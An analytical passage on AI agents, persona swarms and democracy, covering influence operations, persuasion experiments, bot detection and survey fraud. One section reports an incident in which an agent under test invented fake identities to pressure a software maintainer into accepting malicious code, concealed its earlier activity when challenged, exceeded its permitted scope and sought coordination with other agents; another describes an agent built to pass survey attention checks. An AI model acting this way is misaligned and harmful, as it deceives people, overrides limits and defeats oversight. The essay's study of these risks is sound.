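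Operators with political aims have gone further. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run about 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts and decided when a persona should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. The operation comes close to the definition of a swarm because its personas had lasting identities and a shared aim, they worked on more than one platform, and a model made many of the tactical decisions. In June 2025 OpenAI described an operation, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts and then replies to them, so that they looked like spontaneous discussion. This attempt at synthetic consensus drew little real engagement.

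*AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, points to a growing industry in fake online personas. In July 2024 the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked bot farm that used AI and had 968 accounts on X posing as Americans. Documents released by an institute at Vanderbilt University describe GoLaxy, a system that profiles people and deploys AI personas for large operations. Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises control of "thousands of social accounts". These examples are evidence that fake people are for sale, but much weaker evidence that they work, since sellers of influence have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

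Marcus and colleagues also cite an estimate that roughly one in five accounts or posts in online conversations about major events was automated. Automated accounts include news feeds and alert services that don't impersonate people, so the estimate doesn't measure how common swarms are.

An agent may also create fake supporters without being told to. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make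 it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also went outside their permitted scope in runs without this fault. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

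In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated reruns in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced problems.

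Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It used invented people to put pressure on a person who was preventing it from finishing its task. An agent whose owner had asked it to win a planning dispute could use the same tactic. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents had discovered and used the accounts it left behind. This was a rudimentary form of coordination that no operator had set up.

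### Supply is not exposure

People can read only so much in a day, so a million new posts don't attract any more attention in total, and a post that nobody reads can't create a false impression. The best evidence for this objection comes from the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 Americans through that year's presidential campaign. The participants answered surveys in April and October and reported after the election how they had voted. They also let the researchers see whom they followed on Twitter, so the researchers could collect the 1.2 billion posts that could have appeared in their timelines.

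The researchers estimate that at least 32 million Americans could have seen a post from the Internet Research Agency's accounts. But 1% of users received 70% of the exposures (appearances of a Russian post in someone's timeline), and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, participants had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their timelines, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, though the typical participant had no Russian posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the Russian posts mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump.

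Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian posts and changes in people's positions on issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. Their best estimate was that the posts lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. For all but one of 18 measures of attitudes, they ruled out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which most social scientists would call small.

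The study can't rule out every effect, because exposure wasn't random and the researchers could see which posts were available to a user but not which ones the user read. They also had no data on Facebook or Instagram. Most of the exposures fell on 1% of the 1,496 participants, or roughly 15 people, most of whom were probably committed Republicans. The results are therefore weak evidence of how heavy exposure would affect an undecided voter, because hardly any undecided voters were heavily exposed.

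Just 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in participants' timelines. Most of the agency's accounts had almost no audience, so thousands more of the same kind would probably have added very little to its reach.

Schroeder and colleagues' point about the limits of human labor doesn't answer the objection if it means only that posts would be cheaper. Their better argument is that agents could learn how to get an audience. Agents could find the communities most open to a message, win followers there and drop whatever gets no response. The data from 2016 suggest why this might matter. Most participants encountered Russian posts because an ordinary account they followed had shared one, and by election day retweets made up 75–80% of exposures. An operator whose personas had earned the trust of ordinary users would get much more help from them in spreading its posts. Fake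 likes could also persuade a ranking algorithm to show a post to more users.

Keijzer and Mäs argue in *The strength of weak bots* that limited contact with humans can even be an advantage for bots. In their simulation, when a bot slightly shifts the opinions of a few users, those users stay close enough to their friends' views to keep influencing them. A stronger bot shifts its contacts' opinions so far that their friends stop listening to them. This would explain why bots' messages can travel widely although the bots reach few people directly, but the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

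Attention would remain scarce even if every operator became good at winning it. Rival swarms, advertisers, celebrities and real activists would all compete for it, and those with their own AI agents would improve too. The operations that Anthropic and OpenAI described used capable models and still didn't find a large audience. They are a biased sample, since a company can report only the operations it catches, but there is no strong reason to assume that the ones it missed did much better.

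Some uses of a swarm don't depend on a mass audience. A swarm could use thousands of personas to abuse one journalist, and Schroeder and colleagues fear that targets will withdraw from public life before anyone has established that the abuse was artificial. They also describe the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant to be collected as training data for language models. If so, chatbots could later repeat the falsehoods to people who never visited the websites.

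In 2016, researchers also didn't measure the outcome a synthetic consensus would change first, namely people's beliefs about what others think. Eady and colleagues asked people for their own positions and the candidates' positions, but not how many other Americans shared them. A campaign could mislead people about how common a view is, and discourage some of them from speaking, without changing anyone's opinion. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), a study of online debate about protests, likewise found an effect on activists' mood but none on how much they took part. Researchers could test swarms better by randomly exposing people to fake agreement, then asking them what they think the public believes and whether they would say what they believe themselves.

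The objection is weakest where somebody has to read everything. A councillor with 200 comments on a planning application, or a maintainer with five opinions on a piece of code, will pay attention to each one, and a few personas could make up most of what they see. But these readers also have more reason, and often more means, to check than someone scrolling through a feed. The maintainer in AISI's incident rejected the code despite pressure from several fake identities.

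## Persuasion: whether agents change what citizens believe

An agent can stop a resident from being heard in the hospital debate, or it can change her mind. If agents crowd her out, her letter to the council goes unread among thousands, but her opinion doesn't change. If an agent persuades her, she may write a different letter, and the council may read it with care. Step 1 of the argument concerns flooding and counterfeiting, so it could hold even if no one's opinion changed. AI could also change millions of opinions in a debate where everyone is heard.

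Persuasion is a normal part of deliberation, since people give each other reasons partly to change each other's minds. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) calls persuasion an essential part of democracy because it lets societies settle disputes without force. If an agent shows the resident accurate ambulance times and she changes her mind, the agent has improved the debate.

Whether persuasion does harm depends on how it works. If false ambulance times are as convincing as true ones, a region may close a hospital it needs. If an agent hides who is paying for it, a voter has less reason to check its figures. And if one company's model persuades a million people, their votes are no longer independent judgments, however friendly and honest the conversations were. So it matters both how much AI can change people's beliefs and whether it is more persuasive when it is right.

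### What happens when people agree to talk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A typical conversation took nine minutes and moved opinion about 9 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

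Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their messages, which many people expect to be how AI persuades, added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would move a person most, and sent that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Because the small model is of a kind that can run on a laptop, a group without much money could do the same.

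The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give lots of facts and evidence. A model told to do this shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. But the claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive features would shift people's views by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

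However, the falsehoods don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that has to keep producing facts probably runs short of good ones. A developer might therefore be able to make a persuasive model more honest without making it much less persuasive.

It is less clear whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages clearly beat a generic one in the United States. However, the difference in the British study was only about three points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

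Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because most already have a party. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether AI could change voters' views of candidates during real campaigns. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, before the 2025 elections, the models moved opponents by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

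These shifts are larger than those researchers usually measure for video advertisements. Another commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that in the contests between national candidates, the models persuaded only people who were initially opposed, and had the least effect in the polarized United States. Talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. The models were told to stick to the truth, but those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

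Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than expert debaters and professional canvassers. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The 19 canvassers, most of whom had tried to persuade people in thousands of conversations, did slightly worse than the debaters.

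The AI beat human debaters largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

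People couldn't tell which persuaders were making false claims, which is more troubling for deliberation than the size of any of these effects. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Exchanging reasons improves decisions only if bad reasons tend to persuade less than good ones, and in these conversations they didn't. But nobody was arguing the other side. In a public debate, an opponent with an equally capable model could check each claim as it appeared.

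AI can also get people to act without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized. A campaign could use AI to get its own supporters to act without leaving the public any better informed.

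### A chatbot with a secret opinion

All of these people had agreed to take part in a paid study and to discuss whatever the researchers chose. In ordinary life, they might have closed the chat window. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. In one group, the chatbot began arguing against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the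 policy at the end of the eight weeks.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The secret persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

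The secretly persuasive chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 among people who did receive the argument. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is a much weaker case than several hundred words of evidence. Even these remarks made users see the chatbot as slightly more biased and left them less willing to go on using it.

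The comparison probably favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas weeks might have passed between the secret chatbot's last remark and the measurement. In the experiments with debaters, most of a conversation's effect disappeared within months. Still, these results should discourage anyone hoping to change a country's opinions by quietly altering a popular chatbot's instructions.

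They are less informative about agents, because people had to come to this chatbot with a problem. An agent working for a campaign could text a voter, reply to her post or write again a week later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and an agent could hold a real conversation with everyone who answers. Most people probably wouldn't answer, but the agent could raise the subject with all of them.

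### From points to votes

If everyone shifts by 4 points on a 100-point scale, only people within 4 points of the dividing line change sides, and a polarized country has few of them. Someone whose score goes from 10 to 14 will still vote the same way, so a 4-point shift doesn't mean that 4% of voters switch.

Suppose a state has a million voters, and candidate A is losing by 495,000 to 505,000. A needs just over 5,000 people to switch, because each one takes a vote from B and adds one to A. Suppose too that a conversation with A's agent moves B's supporters by 4 points, and that 3% of them are close enough to the line for that to matter. The number of switches is

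B's supporters × share who have the conversation × share of those who switch

If all of B's supporters talked to the agent, about 15,000 would switch and A would win easily. If only 2% did, the agent would reach 10,100 people and persuade about 300 to switch, and A would still lose by about 9,400 votes instead of 10,000. To win, A would need about a third of B's supporters to talk to the agent. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and only a third of the effect lasted, about 100 of those 300 people would still vote for A.

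A much larger share of people could switch on an unfamiliar question, where many start near the middle. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved the average answer by about an eighth of the scale but changed the position of about a fifth of participants. If a fifth of the 10,100 people switched, A would gain about 2,000 votes, which still isn't enough.

But some elections are closer than this one. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. The 300 switches in the first calculation would change the margin by about 600 votes. Velez and colleagues also say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

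If one candidate gains from using agents, the other can use them too, which would cancel out some of the gain. Persuasion by the company that makes the agents is harder to counter if both campaigns and most voters rely on its model and the model produces better arguments for one side. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect this by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

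### Elections since 2024

Simon and Altay argue that people greatly overestimated AI's effect on elections. Countries with nearly half of the world's population held elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted chaos. Simon and Altay conclude that ordinary causes, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI.

They think this was predictable, because campaigns have always found it hard to change votes. Candidates, parties and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. Yet the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effects were very small.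 Voters also judge a new message by what they already believe and whom they trust.

Simon and Altay similarly argue that people who read false stories about an election mostly go looking for them, and that the internet already has more than enough to satisfy them. These stories don't need to be well made, since a real photograph with a misleading caption is enough if it fits what the reader wants to believe. Libertarian Guide's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor analyzed 78 pieces of AI-made political content from the 2024 elections. They saw no intent to deceive in half of them, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

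This is strong evidence against the predictions people made about 2024, but weaker evidence about AI agents. Much of the worry then was about fake images and recordings. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, which found that most campaign teams used AI for jobs like drafting emails and social media posts. So nobody learned what would happen if a campaign deployed thousands of agents that could out-argue a champion debater. In 2025 Simon and Altay could still write that AI wasn't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but the experiments with debaters and canvassers have since shown that it beats skilled humans in written conversation. Their point about attention has held up much better, and the eight-week experiment supports it.

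By the American midterms of November 2026, some voters were using AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates (NPR, *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). On the eve of the election, McQue reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). Such errors can make someone lose her vote without changing her opinion of any candidate. In a Pew survey earlier that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them.

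But politics is a small part of what people discuss with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of them, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

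Even if people rarely ask chatbots how to vote, the requests could add up. If half of American adults each had ten chatbot conversations a week, and 0.01% of those conversations included a request for voting advice, that would be about 130,000 requests a week. These figures don't show whether the answers changed anyone's vote. People who ask for a recommendation may be unusually open to one, but Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics with a chatbot are mostly the politically engaged, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

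### Friends who persuade

The persuaders discussed so far have been strangers or office assistants, but an agent could also be a friend. People give more weight to what a friend says, and they may adopt a friend's opinion partly to please the friend. Winning that trust used to take a person months for each target, which made it impractical for mass persuasion. An AI companion can do it cheaply with many people at once. A human might direct the friendship and step in at important moments, or the agent might pose as a person and run the friendship alone. Users might also befriend a companion knowing it's a machine, and someone who wants to change their politics might then buy the company that runs it.

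If this works, the weak record of political advertising is a poor guide to what companions could do. Unlike an advertisement, a companion can take in a user's replies and wait for a good moment to bring up a subject. Most campaigns fail because they don't get enough attention, but a companion could avoid this problem because its user already wants to talk to it.

Simon and Altay reply that we already know from human relationships how much closeness changes people's politics. Romantic partners tend to agree about politics, but research suggests this is mainly because people choose partners who already agree with them. Couples may grow slightly more alike over the years, but there is little sign that arguments are the reason. If spouses can't argue each other into new political views, it's hard to see why a chatbot could. Users also generally remember that their companion is artificial, which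 may limit its influence.

The comparison with couples is good but not decisive. Most people don't marry to convert someone, and few would patiently try for years without losing their temper. Couples who agreed from the start also have little to persuade each other of. People choose a companion app for reasons other than its politics, so its views could differ from theirs, or change after they have become attached to it.

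The one small piece of evidence comes from Velez and colleagues' experiment, in which secret persuasion had a larger effect on people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than on the rest (0.021). Both effects are tiny, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also spent only four weeks planning trips and checking facts with the chatbot, which gave them little chance to form a friendship with it. A proper test would require researchers to befriend lonely people through a chatbot for months and then secretly try to change their politics, which few ethics boards would allow.

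## Distrust and withdrawal when no one can tell who is human

Suppose the residents of the hospital region find out about the property company's 9,000 personas, and the moderators delete them all. Even if the company changed no one's mind, the residents have learned that a polite neighbor with accurate statistics can be a machine, and they will read the next debate differently.

In the earlier ambulance example, ten independent posts, each twice as likely if the story was true, moved an undecided reader's odds to 1,024 to 1. She might instead believe that for every resident who would post such a report if it were false, nine fake accounts would post it either way. Each post would then multiply her odds by only 1.1, and all ten would leave her at about 2.6 to 1. The residents' true reports would lose nearly all their value as evidence even though she reasoned correctly, and even if no fake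 accounts existed.

### Mistaking machines for people, and people for machines

According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges who held live text chats with GPT-4.5 and a real person at the same time took the model for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had given it a persona. The model did much worse without one, but anyone running a swarm of AI agents would supply a persona.

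People also struggle to recognize AI when they work alongside it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues placed undisclosed AI agents in small teams that solved problems by text chat. Afterwards, 786 participants made 1,572 judgments about which teammates were human, and they were no more accurate than chance. Software could distinguish the agents from the humans very accurately using the same conversations, so a platform may be able to detect agents that its users can't.

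People have been better at telling humans from bots in some tests. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, had people and language models talk in groups of four for three minutes and then say who was human. Some of the models passed as human, but the researchers concluded that people still leave traces in their writing that are recognizable, though not unmistakable. Only 17 people took part, and they knew they were playing a detection game. The paper also describes an earlier online game with over 1.5 million players, who were right in 68% of two-minute chats but only 60% of those with a bot.

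Mistaking real people for AI may matter more for public debate than mistaking AI for people. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants mistook human teammates for AI 27.6% of the time. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of people in discussions without AI thought that someone in the discussion was an AI. Across all the groups in the experiment, the range was 61–66%. Participants answered after the discussion, and the question itself may have given them the idea.

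Suppose a forum has 950 people and 50 agents, and readers mistake 27.6% of the people for agents and spot half of the agents. They will suspect about 262 people and 25 agents, so about nine in ten of the accounts they suspect are human. Forum readers are probably less suspicious than study participants asked to find the AI, but as long as agents are a small minority, even a modest rate of false alarms will lead readers to suspect more people than agents.

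Evidence from real platforms is older. Botometer was a free service that estimated how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyzed over a million checks that the public ran with it between 2020 and 2023. People seldom checked the new, anonymous-looking accounts stereotypical of bots. The typical account checked was nearly four years old and had 591 followers, while an ordinary active account was about half that age and had 154. Checks rose most sharply in 2022, when Elon Musk was arguing with Twitter about how many of its users were bots. Publicity about bots may therefore be enough to make people look for them.

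Users' suspicions had some basis, since accounts that several people had checked got higher bot scores and Twitter suspended them more often. But 85% of the accounts were checked only once, and a lone suspicion was less reliable. Elmas also cites Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that Twitter users increasingly called people bots to discredit and dehumanize them in political arguments. A resident who writes that she can't reach the larger hospital may have to prove she is human before anyone discusses her bus route.

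### The liar's dividend

Public doubt also helps politicians who have been caught doing something wrong, because they can keep support by falsely calling a true story fake. The support they keep this way is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, comparing different responses to a scandal. A false denial could work by leaving voters unsure what had happened, or by rallying the politician's core supporters against the other side.

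Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and both worked better than apologizing or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and in another of the experiments a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain. Schiff and colleagues also found that the denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, which counts against the idea that each false denial makes voters trust the news less. The experiments support a fairly narrow worry, that some politicians will escape blame they deserve.

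The exception for video may not last, because these results were already in a 2023 draft, before convincing AI video was widely available. If voters come to think that anyone can fake a video, a politician may be able to deny a recording as easily as a newspaper report. Denying a written quotation may get easier too. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) had a 2024 model imitate guests on the BBC's debate program *Question Time*. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the imitations as more authentic than the guests' real answers. The participants didn't know that some answers were artificial, and a transcript of live speech can look clumsy beside prepared text. Even so, a real quotation may sound less like the politician than an imitation does, which could make a false denial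 more believable.

Politicians can tell this lie without agents, but agents can make fakes common enough for the denial to be plausible. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may want the public to discover their swarms, because an exposed swarm can cause as much confusion as a successful one.

### Who leaves, and who gets heard

The claim that AI agents are driving people away from public platforms is the least well supported part of the case that they could undermine democracy. Schroeder and colleagues say that people are already moving to private groups as trust in platforms falls, but they give no figures for how many have moved or how much of the shift is due to AI. People also join private groups for privacy or to escape abuse, so even a large measured shift wouldn't show that agents had caused it.

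The limited evidence shows suspicion more clearly than withdrawal. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) examined what people wrote on Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, and quotes one user who was "convinced all of these comments are bots." But these users were still on the app, and many were asking each other for likes. Elmas found that Twitter accounts that someone had checked were more likely than comparable accounts to stop posting afterward. Some of those were bots that Twitter had suspended, so the finding doesn't show that suspicion drove people away.

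If people start to leave, their departure could lead others to leave too. In a forum with 1,000 people and 100 agents, about 9% of participants are agents. If half of the people leave and the agents stay, that share rises to about 17%, and the remaining users have more reason to be suspicious than those who left had.

Schroeder and colleagues think private groups can offer more context, better norms and more safety. Nurses who distrust the hospital forum might speak more frankly in a group chat with people they have met. But the council can't read the chat, and residents who favor the closure can't answer it or learn from it.

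Other users may stay but pay attention only to accounts they already know. Schroeder and colleagues expect both readers and ranking algorithms to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would shift attention from ordinary participants to celebrities and politicians. The Botometer data are not enough to tell whether this is happening. Verified accounts were thirteen times as common among the accounts people checked as among all active accounts, so a badge didn't stop people from suspecting an account, but well-known accounts also have more readers who might check them.

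Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to remove enough fake activity to keep people engaged but not to eliminate it.

### Polls with no people in them

A council that doubts its online forum can commission a poll, but that won't help if agents can answer the poll too.

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to test whether it could pass as a human survey respondent. He gave it a persona with an age, income, education, home state and party, and a memory of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It moved the mouse like a person, took a plausible time to read and typed its answers one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. Pollsters use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent failed only 10 of 6,000. When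 asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. It also declined nearly all the tasks that few humans can do, such as writing a program in the old language FORTRAN.

When given one added instruction to favor a party, the agent favored it on almost every question but still reported its persona's own party truthfully, so a pollster who checked the mix of Democrats and Republicans would have noticed nothing odd. Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The numbers are small because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people.

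Pollsters answered that an AI agent can pass as human in a survey much more easily than it can get into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that the better survey companies keep long-term records of each respondent, check their devices and look for odd patterns across surveys. Westwood never tested whether his agent could pass these checks. The objection is sound, although one of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

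Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* says the threat applies to opt-in surveys, which anyone can sign up for. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites people by mail, so a fraudster can't volunteer. Pew estimates that someone with five AI accounts could make $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only $22 by having AI answer Pew's. Westwood agrees that polls based on random addresses are probably immune.

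Estimates of how many agents are already answering surveys differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a study funded by Prolific found signs of AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could check its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), a later independent study, reported higher figures. Of 211 people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed its tests for AI agents. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers.

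Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew their tests in advance to build an agent that could beat them. The agent was never caught on the four tests it attempted. The researchers think such agents are unlikely to be common, because this one cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. That loss should deter someone who wants to make money, but not someone who wants to change a headline. At that price, 52 fake responses would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts accepted and invited.

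Bad polls can influence public debate without any AI. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the Bible Society withdrew a 2025 report of rising church attendance in England and Wales after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent respondents in its data. Journalists had been discussing the reported revival for about a year, and nobody has shown that the respondents were AI. In August 2026 the pollsters' professional association, AAPOR (2026), reported that an organization had admitted to inventing entire polls, which is easier than infiltrating a real one. At least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a candidate had shared the invented polls.

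Well-funded pollsters will probably still be able to measure national opinion, since they can keep recruiting by mail. A region arguing about one small hospital is less likely to pay for mail recruitment. If it uses a cheap opt-in poll, the company that filled the forum could fill the poll too, and the council would see the same result from two apparently independent sources.

### Readers who trusted less and read more

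All of this could lead people to give up on public information, but a field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, suggests that some will respond differently. In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues randomly gave 17,199 of its readers one of two quizzes (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). One group looked at pairs of pictures and tried to say which were AI-generated. They got 28% right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. The other group had to say where photographs were taken, and got 88% right.

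The AI quiz made readers much more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly reduced their trust in every news source the researchers asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. But over the next three days these readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more than the other group. Five months later, about 3% of them had canceled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

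Campante and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how much people trust a source from how much they need it. AI fakes make every source less reliable, but a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less reliability than a social media feed does. A reader can therefore trust the newspaper a little less and still have more reason to read it. If so, people may not be abandoning the news even when surveys show that they trust it less.

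The experiment is good evidence about people who already have a newspaper they trust. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and on average they rated their trust in the paper at 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and the quiz had no effect on light readers' visits. Someone who gets her news from TikTok and distrusts newspapers might respond to the same quiz by ignoring the news. The worry also seems to have faded, since a smaller survey in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern. A three-question quiz is mild compared with years of living among fakes, and those years could either strengthen people's habit of turning to a trusted source or wear them out.

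A retreat to trusted outlets could help or harm democracy, depending on what democracy needs from public debate. On Przeworski's minimal account, citizens need to know who won an election and whether the next one will be fair, and a few careful news organizations can tell them that. By that standard, the retreat would help as long as the losing side trusts at least one outlet that reports the count accurately. It would make things worse if each party's supporters turned to an outlet that told them they had won.

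Deliberative democrats care about who gets to speak as well as whether reports are accurate. Schroeder and colleagues describe a return from many people talking to many others to a few broadcasting to the rest. They say this could either weaken democracy or make it more resilient, depending on whether the outlets are open, varied and transparent. People who can't pay for a subscription newspaper can't read it, and most of its readers never appear in it. A public that relies on a handful of outlets is also easier for a government to control.

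In the hospital debate, the local paper could repair much of the damage by timing the ambulances itself and publishing the results. That would settle a factual dispute that residents can no longer resolve by trusting each other's posts. But the night-shift nurse who used to post on the forum would be heard only if a reporter called her.

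## Overloaded institutions: comments, courts and legislatures

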